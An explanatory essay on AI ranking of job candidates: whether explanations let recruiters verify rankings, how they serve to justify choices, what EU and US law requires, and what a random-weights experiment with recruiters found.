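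Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with five human-written CVs and five AI versions of them competing for four interviews. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. Sales and accounting were among the fields with the largest advantage.

Suppose Daan has the employer's model rewrite his CV summary and Noor writes her own. The explanation might then cite Daan's "strong grounding in payroll", and the recruiter would find the diploma in his CV. The wording that earned him extra credit is also in the CV, but nothing marks it as the reason. The recruiter can't detect its influence by checking the facts, because they are the same in both versions of his CV.

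The term "self-preference" may be slightly misleading. Results were mixed when the models compared their own summaries with those of other models. With writing quality controlled, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over GPT-4o's by 12%, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's text over its own. A good part of the effect could therefore be a preference for machine-written prose in general, which would still put Noor at a disadvantage.

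The size of the effect in real products is uncertain. Xu and colleagues gave the models only the summaries, without a particular vacancy, and made them choose one summary. Forced choices can create preferences that otherwise barely exist. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties in a separate test, some ethnic groups looked severely disadvantaged, but when they allowed ties, seven of nine models returned a tie at least 94% of the time. Chen and Xiao didn't test self-preference. Xu and colleagues also randomized the order of the summaries, which controls for one known distortion. Still, a tool that scores each CV separately might show a much smaller effect.

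Employers can also reduce it. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text lowered the figure for GPT-4o from 82% to 61%, and for LLaMA 3.3-70B from 79% to 30%. Adding two smaller models and taking a majority vote lowered the figure for the three models tested to between 23% and 30%. Only the people who configure the software can make these changes.

### Do explanations help only when people can verify the answer?

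If recruiters can check the facts about a candidate but not the reasons for the ranking, are the explanations still useful? Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, in general, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. By improvement they mean complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

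If an AI claims that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit but gives no explanation, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a path, the person can quickly trace it and reject it if it runs through a wall. In contrast, a chart of the factors behind a prediction that someone will reoffend shows what influenced the prediction, but the person looking at it still can't tell whether the prediction is right.

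Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 tasks showed it, and in those three people also achieved it with just the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The pattern is striking, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own classification of the explanations. None of the tasks involved hiring. The closest are probably lending and the prediction of income and reoffending, none of which showed complementary performance.

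Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, disagree. They treat an explanation as a piece of information and ask how much it could improve a decision. Let $X$ be the information about the case, $\hat{Y}$ the model's output, and $Z$ an explanation computed from those two. If $R$ is the best result that a perfectly rational decision-maker could expect, then

$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

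The explanation adds nothing for such a person, because everything in it was already in $X$ and $\hat{Y}$. Real recruiters aren't perfectly rational, and an explanation can help by pointing them to information they would have missed. In this account, verifiability matters only to the extent that the explanation reveals the right answer, and other kinds of information can help too. A warning that the model often misjudges career changers wouldn't help a recruiter verify anything about Noor, but it could prompt them to read her CV more carefully.

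Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, even though highlights don't let anyone verify that a review is fake. Random highlights raised it by 7 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on which words were highlighted. Fok and Weld argue that such gains occur because explanations of almost any quality make people follow the AI more, which helps whenever the AI is better at the task than they are. They list this task among those in which people and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone.

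The two sides are partly using different standards. Guo and colleagues count any improvement over having no explanation, while Fok and Weld want the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone. An employer who intends to keep a recruiter involved anyway might be satisfied with the first standard. But if decisions improve because the recruiter follows the AI more often, they will get worse wherever the ranking is worse than the recruiter's own judgement, and the recruiter can't easily tell where that is.

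### A ranking has no path to trace

Candidate ranking is a hard case for verification, because no correct order exists for the recruiter to compare the list with. Parts of the case for Noor are easier to check than others:

| Claim | What would check it |
|---|---|
| Her CV lists three years of payroll work | Reading the CV |
| She did that work, and did it well | References, a test or an interview |
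| She would like this job | A phone call |
| She would do the job well | Hiring her and waiting |
| She would do it better than Daan or Eva | Nothing available, since the company hires only one of them |
| Her payroll work put her first | Rescoring her without it |

Explanations can make the first of these checks easier. Workday's "Fit & Gap" view, for example, links each claim to a line in the CV. There is some evidence from other fields that sources and explanations have different effects. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI answers relied on the AI less when they saw passages from the source document, and more when they saw an explanation written by a language model.

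Agencies have an advantage because they can check a score by phone. A Jobindex score mostly predicts whether a candidate will welcome the job, so a recruiter can call the candidate and ask. An employer whose software predicts success in the job has no such quick check, and may wait a year to learn whether the prediction was right about one person.

Fok and Weld discuss a version of the maze that is closer to a ranking, where the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest. They expect that showing only the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, because a person can't judge whether it is the shortest without seeing the others. They think showing the shortest path to each exit should help. They didn't test this, but the reasoning applies well to shortlists. A paragraph about Noor can show that she is a plausible candidate. To judge whether she belongs above Daan, the recruiter needs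 the same information about Daan and anyone else who might deserve the place.

Even a full comparison of the candidates wouldn't settle their order, because people can disagree about which one is better. Noor has the experience and Daan has the diploma, so the choice depends on what the company values. Sometimes the candidates may be equally qualified. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on pairs of equally qualified candidates and gave them the option of choosing neither. When the CVs contained signals of race or gender, most models still picked a winner more than 10% of the time. Any explanation that attributed such a choice to better qualifications would be wrong.

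The missing answer also undermines the hiring manager's plan to trust a model that performs well. Fok and Weld think it is reasonable for people to rely on an AI if they can expect it to do better than they would, even if it turns out to be wrong in a particular case. But forming that expectation requires a track record for both, and an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done. Fok and Weld add that someone who defers to the AI purely because of its past performance can't improve on it, since they don't use their own judgement.

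Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. This is a serious objection to worrying about hidden reasons, because if Noor's CV shows that she meets the requirements, the recruiter can sensibly call her, whatever the model's real reason for putting her first. The argument is much weaker for the decision not to call the person in fortieth place, whose CV nobody opened and who may have lost out because of a name or a summary they wrote themselves. It also applies only to one decision at a time. A recruiter can't see a shift of 3 percentage points in a single shortlist, but an auditor could find it by rescoring thousands of altered CVs.

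## How do explanations serve to justify a choice to others?

An agency recruiter who picks Noor must persuade her to talk to the transport company and persuade someone at the company to see her. The recruiter's supervisor may also ask why Noor made the list. A rejected candidate may want to know why they were left off, and occasionally a regulator or a court will ask too.

The same reason won't justify a choice to everyone. Schellingerhout and colleagues point out in their 2023 co-design study that a high salary can be a good reason for a candidate to consider a vacancy. It gives the company no reason to choose that candidate, since the company would pay that salary to anyone it hired.

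### Persuading the client and the candidate

The two recruiters in that study found text useful in large part because it helped them persuade others. They could use some paragraphs almost word for word to convince a company or a candidate, whereas a bar chart or graph is hard to read out over the phone.

Recruiters shouldn't always pass the explanation on to the client word for word. Noor's explanation includes the sentence "She has no experience in transport", which the recruiter needs to know but might prefer to raise in their own way. Eva's might mention that she would rather lead a team, which she may not want an employer to hear before the interview. Schellingerhout and colleagues note that some facts relevant to a match are confidential or sensitive for one of the parties. So the recruiter edits the text, probably cutting the drawbacks first, and the client reads a sales pitch that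 still looks like the software's assessment.

A client mainly wants evidence that the candidate meets the requirements, in a form they can check before spending an hour on an interview. A short text or a checklist with references to the CV works well. The client may also want to know how the recruiter chose among several good candidates, which the model's explanation can't show. *Toward a traceable, explainable, and fairJD/Resume recommendation system* (2022), a research proposal, planned a separate report for the hiring company that would explain the criteria the recruiter had used to pick someone from the top of the list. The recruiter would get the selection criteria and a comparison of the best-ranked candidates, and the job seeker would get possible reasons for acceptance or refusal.

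A candidate whom a recruiter approaches wants to know what the job offers and whether the company is likely to be interested. Schellingerhout and colleagues cite an online dating experiment by Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2018), in which explanations that covered both parties worked better than one-sided ones when a wrong choice had significant consequences. A recruiter taking this approach would tell Noor that the job is full-time payroll, which she wants, and that she has three years of experience when the company asks for two. Dating differs from recruitment, but both require each side to accept the other.

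### Showing the graph to a supervisor

The same recruiters saw little use for the graph in their daily work, but one thought it would be "very nice" for backing up a decision in a meeting where people expect reports. The researchers described the appeal as a more "objective" explanation (their quotation marks). The recruiters would show the simplified version and keep the full graph for questions about a particular skill or past job.

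The full graph suits such questions fairly well. If someone asks whether Noor's Excel skills counted, the recruiter can look for the link in the graph, whereas a short text might leave Excel out to save space. But the graph can't show whether the skill helped or hurt her ranking.

One recruiter also said they didn't need the explanation to start calling people, and described it as "more of a convenience when you want to understand the reasoning". The general idea was enough for them to act on. If this is typical, recruiters would choose candidates this way, with little influence from the graph, and then use the graph to defend their choice.

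These are two recruiters' expectations, and the researchers did not observe either of them justifying a choice to a supervisor or client. The study's two hiring managers talked more about checking the model and looking at alternative candidates than about defending a choice, although many hiring managers also must convince a boss.

### A good case for anyone

There is arguably nothing wrong with this. A client who receives only Noor's name and a score of 0.69 has to take the match on trust, but one who also reads that she ran a monthly payroll can ask how many employees it covered, call the bakery chain, or object that bakery shifts are nothing like drivers' hours. It doesn't matter much whether the recruiter decided before looking for reasons. A judge may also reach a verdict before writing the opinion, and a higher court can still examine the opinion and overturn the verdict. Written reasons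 also let a supervisor notice if the recruiter demanded transport experience from Daan but not from Noor.

This argument is flawed because an appeal court hears from the losing side and the client usually doesn't. The recruiter sends the client only the case for Noor and leaves the cases for Daan and Eva in the database. Those would also have sounded good, since Daan has a new diploma and Eva has eight years at a bus company. If the software can write a persuasive paragraph about almost anyone, a persuasive paragraph about Noor is weak evidence that she is the right choice.

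Some invented numbers show how weak. Suppose a client thinks that a candidate from this agency has an even chance of being a good fit, and that the software produces a persuasive paragraph for 95% of good fits and 85% of poor ones. After reading one, the client should put the chance at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.85} \approx 0.53$$

If the software managed it for only 30% of the poor fits, the figure would be 0.76. How well the paragraph is written makes no difference to this calculation. What matters is how often the software would have written something equally convincing about the wrong person. (The client can of course learn more by checking the facts in the paragraph.)

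Meaningless explanations can even be easier to reconcile with a choice than real ones. Schellingerhout reports that in the team's later experiment, participants were less likely to feel they disagreed with the model when the explanations were randomly generated, which left them free to follow their own reasoning.

A chart may also make a recruiter's preference look like a measurement. A supervisor who saw both a graph and ChatGPT's summary of it, as in the 2023 study, might think there were two pieces of evidence for Noor when there was only one. Schellingerhout notes that the "correct" matches used to train and test these systems often come from recruiters, and are therefore not objective truths. If a model was trained this way, the scores in its graph may roughly reflect what earlier recruiters thought of similar people.

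Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different claims. "Noor ran a payroll for three years, and here is the line in her CV" is a good justification, because the client can check it and it doesn't depend on the software. "The system ranked her first, as this graph shows" is a poor one unless the supervisor knows how often the system is right.

### Does having to answer to someone make recruiters more careful?

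Recruiters might read CVs more carefully if they know that someone will ask for their reasons. In the review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think more carefully only if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to shift their own views towards those of the audience. If they have already committed themselves to an opinion, they put their effort into defending it.

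Recruitment often fails these conditions. A recruiter who knows that the transport company's owner likes diplomas can simply send Daan. A supervisor who asks about a shortlist after it has gone to the client will mostly hear a defence of it, which the software makes very easy to produce.

It also matters what people have to justify. In *Effects of Procedure and Outcome Accountability on Interview Validity* (Brtek and Motowidlo, 2002), people judged videotaped job interviews more accurately when they had to justify how they had reached their judgements, and less accurately when they had to answer for the result. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), however, reports that students on a simulated flight task relied less blindly on automation when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

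The two experiments had conflicting results on whether holding people responsible for accuracy helps. This may be because the flight simulator's instruments showed the right answer, so more effort directly improved accuracy. Interviewers, and recruiters with a list of candidates, have nothing similar to check. Neither experiment involved explained rankings, so any lesson for recruiters is partly a guess. Still, a supervisor would probably learn more by asking which CVs the recruiter opened and whom they passed over than by asking "Why Noor?", because the recruiter can answer that by repeating the software's explanation.

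Accountability could also push recruiters towards the top of the list, though this effect is plausible rather than measured. A recruiter who chooses Noor can point to her first place and a ready-made explanation. A recruiter who phones Eva, finds that she is willing to move, and prefers her has to write the case from scratch and explain why the software was wrong. If the recruiter's supervisor is critical, Noor is the safer choice even if Eva is the better candidate.

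### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. This includes systems that screen or filter applications, according to *Deployer obligations*, a page by the Austrian regulator RTR. The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that makes the software, from the deployer, here the agency or employer that uses it.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the official text as amended in 2026, requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, so the article doesn't clearly require a reason for every candidate's score. Under the Service Desk's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output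 correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and decide not to use it.

The Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Deployers must also tell candidates that they are subject to the system, but this notice contains no reasons.

The Service Desk's *Article 86* lets candidates ask a deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of a decision if the deployer used the output of a high-risk system to make it, the decision significantly affects them, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

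An honest answer to a rejected applicant would be quite different from the paragraph the recruiter saw. It might be, "The software ranked 200 applications. Our recruiter opened the first 30, and yours was number 84." An employer might be reluctant to send that, but it describes the software's role far better than a paragraph about the applicant's skills would.

The articles also have different starting dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 for hiring software. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention, so it kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Formally, a candidate's right to an explanation therefore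 began sixteen months before the recruiter's right to software they can interpret.

For now, candidates may have trouble using their right to an explanation under Article 86. The Omnibus also amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts systems that haven't changed significantly from Article 86 too. The legislators also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. An employer who refused a request today would have a reasonable argument, though a candidate could reply that the legislators postponed certain sections but not Article 86.

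### A right to the actual reasons

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, clarified that right. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at that rating.

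The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

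The agency could work this out for Daan from the scores in the earlier example. If more payroll experience had raised his employer-side score from 0.45 to 0.54, his combined score would have been just above Noor's 0.69 and he would have ranked first. He could use this to decide whether to take a junior payroll job, or to object that the software had overlooked some payroll work in his CV.

The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court thought the company's information suggested that she was creditworthy, although the actual assessment was unfavourable. The Court of Justice replied that the company had to explain how it had reached the actual result. A fluent explanation would probably fail this test if a second language model wrote it without access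 to how the first one scored the candidate.

Explaining a ranking can expose other people's data, a problem that credit scores mostly avoid. The customer's credit score depended on her own data, but Daan's place also depends on Noor's and Eva's, so the agency couldn't fully explain why he came second without revealing something about them. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the case, says that when an explanation involves other people's data or trade secrets, the company must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access as a rule just because a trade secret is involved, so it isn't enough for the agency to say that its algorithm is confidential.

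This right covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". The GDPR's own example is e-recruiting "without any human intervention", so the right doesn't seem to apply when a recruiter reads the CVs and makes up their own mind. But it may still apply in some cases where a person makes the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Court ruled in SCHUFA, an earlier case also about credit scoring, that a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If courts apply this ruling to hiring, a candidate's right to an explanation could depend on how much the recruiter relies on the ranking, and would be strongest where the recruiter simply calls whoever is at the top.

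Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of the decisions that the GDPR leaves out, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. Neither right helps people who don't know that software ranked them. Under a recital of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, deployers should tell people about the system and their right to an explanation. Recitals help interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

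### What American law requires

The United States has no general right to an explanation of a hiring score, but a lawsuit against Eightfold could create something similar. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* as a test of whether scoring tools fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This federal law already covers background checks by outside companies. An employer who intends to reject someone because of such a check must first give them a copy of the report, and the person can dispute errors with the company that produced it.

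If Eightfold's scores count as consumer reports, candidates could see what the employer saw and dispute it. The right to dispute would probably be more useful for facts than for judgements. Daan could point out that the software had missed his diploma, but it is much less clear how he would prove that his score should be 4 out of 5 instead of 3.

California's privacy regulator finalised rules in 2025 that come closer to the European approach. From January 2027, businesses that let software replace human judgement in hiring must explain its logic and outcome to candidates who ask. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A good explanation for the recruiter could therefore remove the duty to give one to the candidate. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023,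 requires bias audits and notices to candidates, but not reasons for individual scores.

| Rule | Explanation to the recruiter or hiring manager | Explanation to the candidate | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, enough to interpret the output | No | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No | Notice only | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, on the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but existing systems may be exempt |
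| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | No | Yes, for automated decisions | 2018 |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | No | A copy of the report, if scores count as reports | Before the courts |
| California privacy rules | No, but a user who understands the output can take the tool outside the rules | Yes, on request | January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | Notice only | 2023 |

### Reasons as evidence in court

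Most American disputes over hiring software are about discrimination, where explanations can become evidence even though no law required them. The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). The suit alleges that Workday's software weeded out applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge allowed claims under California law to go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there.

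How much an explanation helps the defence depends on the type of claim. If applicants argue that software screens out older people at a higher rate, the court looks at the results for the whole group and at whether the selection criteria are related to the job. Even many sensible explanations of individual candidates' rankings don't rebut that claim, because each can be accurate while the overall pattern is discriminatory.

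If an applicant claims that an employer deliberately rejected them because of their age, the reasons for that particular rejection matter a great deal. The employer has to state a legitimate reason, and the applicant can try to show that it is a pretext. A record of the reason made at the time helps the employer if it is true. But the applicant's expert may be able to rescore the CV, and if the stated reason made no difference to the score, the record becomes evidence for the applicant.

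Courts can also treat changing reasons as a sign of pretext, so an agency or employer takes a risk if it follows the otherwise sensible advice to give each audience its own explanation. Suppose the client read that Noor was chosen for experience, the supervisor saw a graph in which "HR assistant" had the thickest line, and Eva heard that she lived too far away. All three explanations could be true, but Eva's lawyer would still ask which one was the reason for the decision.

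## Does what the explanation says change which candidate is chosen?

Researchers can test whether an explanation affects a decision by changing the explanation and seeing whether people still make the same choice. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024) did this in *Creating Healthy Friction* with ten recruiters, ten hiring managers and ten job candidates. Each person chose twice from the same five options. In one round they saw the model's own explanations, and in the other they saw explanations with random numbers in place of the importance weights. Only seven of the 30 people changed their choice.

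### The same facts with different weights

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They expected people to decide faster and more accurately with the real explanations, and to rate the system as more useful, transparent and trustworthy. They found participants through their own networks and through Randstad, the agency that had helped with the 2023 interviews. Nearly all took part by video call, sharing their screens and thinking aloud.

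Recruiters and hiring managers read a vacancy and picked the best of five candidates. Job candidates read someone else's CV and picked a vacancy for that person. The data again came from the Chinese job site Zhaopin, and ChatGPT turned its records into readable CVs. Each option came with a text, a bar chart and a graph, which participants could switch on and off.

Suppose Noor was one of the five. The real text might call her payroll experience "very important" and her Excel skills "somewhat important", and the random one might swap the two ratings. Both texts would correctly state that she had run a payroll and knew Excel.

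Participants earned 3 points for correctness if they chose the option with the strongest recorded match on Zhaopin, and fewer points if they chose a weaker match.

| | Recruiters, random weights | Recruiters, real weights | Hiring managers, random weights | Hiring managers, real weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0–3) | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Decision time (minutes) | 5.0 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
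| Transparency (1–10) | 6.70 | 7.20 | 7.05 | 7.30 |
| Usefulness (1–10) | 5.85 | 6.45 | 6.80 | 7.05 |
| Trust (1–10) | 5.35 | 5.55 | 6.70 | 7.00 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The smallest p-value among the hiring professionals was 0.35, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Still, all three groups decided a little faster with the real weights and gave higher ratings on every scale, so there may be a small benefit that 30 people were too few to reveal. However, correctness was lower with the real weights in all three groups.

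The published averages, standard deviations and test statistics are detailed enough to work out the individual correctness scores. With random weights, nine recruiters scored 2 and one scored 0. With real weights, seven scored 2 and three scored 0, so at least two recruiters must have changed their choice. The same arithmetic shows that at least one hiring manager switched, scoring 3 with random weights and 0 with real ones, as did at least four job candidates. These minimums add up to seven, the total number of people who switched, so nobody else did. Therefore 17 of the 20 hiring professionals chose the same person both times, and the apparent harm from the real explanations comes entirely from the other three.

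### How participants read past the weights

The candidate whom recruiters and hiring managers chose most often had work experience similar to the advertised job. The real explanation gave this experience the highest weight, while the random one gave it a below-average weight. Participants described it as the model's main argument even when they saw the random explanation, because they assumed that the model's best reason was the same as their own.

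Most participants used the explanations as a source of facts. They read that a candidate had relevant experience, then decided for themselves how much it mattered. This is much like the briefing that the recruiters in the 2023 interviews had asked for. The neglect was only partial, because participants used the facts in the text but neglected the information about how the model had reached its score.

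The text format made this easy to do. Recruiters and job candidates relied mostly on the text, and three participants never looked at the graph or chart. In a graph, a weight of 0.7 looks very different from one of 0.2. Schellingerhout points out that text that calls them "moderately high" and "fairly low" is accurate, but readers easily gloss over the difference. Participants who relied more on the visual explanations noticed the change more and rated the real version as slightly more useful.

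Participants also used the explanations to defend choices they had already made, whether or not the weights supported those choices, as long as the explanation didn't badly contradict them. One person justified a choice by the "little more emphasis" on the candidate's qualifications in accounting and finance, though the weights in that explanation were random. A recruiter who did this at work could sincerely tell a supervisor that the system had picked Noor for her payroll experience when that experience had hardly counted.

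Recruiters who read their own reasoning into the explanation may still choose well, since those who know the field may judge better than the model how much each qualification should count. But they will miss signs of problems with the ranking. If the model gave more weight to Noor's Excel skills than to her payroll work, for example, that would be a good reason to worry about the rest of the list.

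### The thicker lines

The weights did affect at least one choice. A participant comparing two candidates using the real graphs noticed that one had thicker lines and took this to show a "much stronger" connection to the vacancy. The participant chose that candidate, who was the wrong one according to the Zhaopin records.

Schellingerhout and colleagues attribute such cases to friction, where something in the explanation makes the user stop and reconsider. They say the random explanations caused less friction because they contained no strong argument. They call this friction potentially healthy, which may be true in general. The experiment provides some evidence that the real weights caused friction, but none that the friction was healthy, because the three hiring professionals who changed their choice all scored worse with the real weights.

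The participant may also have misread the lines. As in the 2023 graphs, a thick line showed only that something had counted, so it could have marked the model's main reason against the candidate. No participant raised this possibility, although several were puzzled that something they considered irrelevant had a high weight. Some also assumed that the five options were the model's top five, and therefore that every argument had to favour the candidate.

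The descriptions of the random weights are also hard to reconcile. In the main text, the researchers write that most paths through the random graphs had roughly equal weights, while an important path in a real graph could have a weight above 0.9. In the appendix, they describe an example in which the random weights varied considerably more than the real ones. Both could be true if the weights of single links varied a lot but averaged out along each path. But participants also saw the single links, so it's unclear whether the random graphs looked as inconclusive as the friction account requires.

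### What was, and wasn't, random

The "random explanations" kept every fact about the candidates the same, and their text often differed from the real explanations by only a few words. The researchers acknowledge that most people couldn't notice the difference and recommend that future experiments compare real explanations with fully random ones.

The experiment supports only the conclusion that changing the stated importance of the facts had little effect on people's choices. The facts themselves may still have had an effect. For example, more recruiters might well have chosen Daan if the text had wrongly credited him with three years of payroll work. Every round included explanations, so the results also can't show whether people would have chosen differently, or more slowly, from the CVs alone.

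The experiment also provides little evidence about how people follow a ranking. The five options appeared in random order, so participants couldn't simply accept the first one. They also had about a minute per candidate, which is more than a recruiter with a hundred CVs would usually have. A recruiter in a hurry might rely on the stated weights more than these participants did, or might not read the explanation at all.

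People also saw the same five options twice, which probably reduced the number who switched. By the second round they had already chosen someone and told the interviewer why, and some said they didn't need to look at the explanations again. They were usually faster the second time, whichever version came first. The researchers also compared decision times using only each person's first round and still found no significant difference, but this comparison had only ten people of each type, split between the two versions.

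### What counted as correct?

The correctness scores are even less reliable. For each job seeker and employer, Zhaopin recorded whether they had no interaction, one had browsed the other's page, the site had presented them to each other, or they had matched. The researchers treated the option furthest along this scale as the right answer. But a good candidate may have no interaction with an employer because the employer never came across them. And the participants were Dutch professionals working from CVs written by ChatGPT, so they couldn't know everything that had mattered to the employer in China.

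The reconstructed scores suggest that this was a serious problem. No recruiter scored 3 in either round, so none of the ten ever chose the "correct" candidate. Nine of them scored 2 with random weights, so they probably mostly agreed with one another on someone else. If the five options were worth 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 points, a person choosing blindly would average 1.2. All 30 participants together averaged 1.33 with random weights and 1.03 with real ones. It seems more likely that the recorded match is a poor measure of who was the best candidate than that experienced recruiters are hardly better than chance at this task, especially since the recruiters agreed so much. It is therefore risky to draw conclusions from the finding that people did slightly worse with real explanations.

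The researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test, which was also a poor fit because it is meant for comparing two separate groups, and the same people took part in both rounds. A paired test, which looks at how each person's answers changed, would usually be more sensitive. With ten recruiters in each round, an unpaired test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations or larger. For the recruiters' usefulness ratings, that is about 2.7 points out of 10. The observed difference was 0.6 points, so the experiment leaves open whether the real weights made the system seem more useful.

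A paired test would not change the conclusion about correctness, because so few people changed their choice. All three hiring professionals who switched did worse with the real weights, but three people would all move in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

The strongest evidence from this experiment is what participants said while choosing. They attributed their own favourite argument to a model whose displayed weights contradicted it, which is fairly direct evidence that they weren't taking in the weights. The quantitative results are compatible with the weights having no effect, helping a little or hurting a little.

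### Has anyone repeated it?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison of real and meaningless explanations with recruiters or hiring managers. Schellingerhout planned a live version in which people would use their own CVs and vacancies instead of role-playing. The team's 2025 paper on OKRA instead compared how accurately different models ranked matches.

Two other hiring experiments can show whether having a report or explanation matters, but not whether its content does, because neither gave anyone a meaningless one for comparison. In *Better Together* (2025), all candidates completed an interview with an AI, and the researchers randomly chose which recruiters saw the resulting report. *Explained, yet misunderstood* compared three kinds of explanation with a dashboard that had none.

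Outside hiring, researchers have tested placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an empty reason for a request if the favour was small. Results with AI are mixed. According to the review in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), one experiment found that real and placebic explanations raised trust equally in a system that recommended healthy choices. In another, on image recognition, people's confidence did depend on whether the explanation was meaningful.

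Shymanski and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which the content of the explanations mattered. They asked 189 Americans to decide when people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and then did ten more without help. During practice, one group saw a real explanation after each case, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group read only that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run, and a third got no explanation.

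In the test, people who had seen real explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for the placebo group and 2.9 for the group with no explanations. The difference between the real and placebo groups was statistically significant, yet both were equally satisfied with the AI. People can learn different amounts and still give similar ratings, which is another reason not to rely on the ratings in the hiring experiment.

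Two differences could explain why content mattered for pensions but hardly at all for candidates. Beginners learned a rule from the pension explanations that they could apply to the next case, whereas recruiters already have rules for judging a CV and don't learn a new one from seeing how much weight one candidate's experience received. The pension experiment also replaced all of the explanation's content, while the hiring experiment changed only the emphasis.

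Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) argue in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that comparing explanations is meaningless if people can judge the answer without them, since people may then ignore the explanations. They therefore had participants judge AI answers to science problems too hard for the participants to solve. The recruiters in the hiring experiment could read the CVs and form their own view, so by this standard the experiment was almost bound to find little effect.

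This objection is a good one if the aim is to measure how persuasive an explanation can be. But recruiters at work usually have the CV, and the practical question is whether the explanation adds anything to it, so it would be a mistake to take the CVs away. The objection is stronger for long lists, where recruiters have the CVs but no time to read most of them.

### When the presence or format matters more than the content

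The presence or format of an explanation can also change decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted students' results or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, but none of the three styles significantly changed the accuracy of their decisions.

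Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, included a placebo text in their experiments on forecasts of household energy use. Adding a text raised readers' confidence, regardless of its content. However, the readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 standing in for people, so this is at most a hint about how a recruiter would react.

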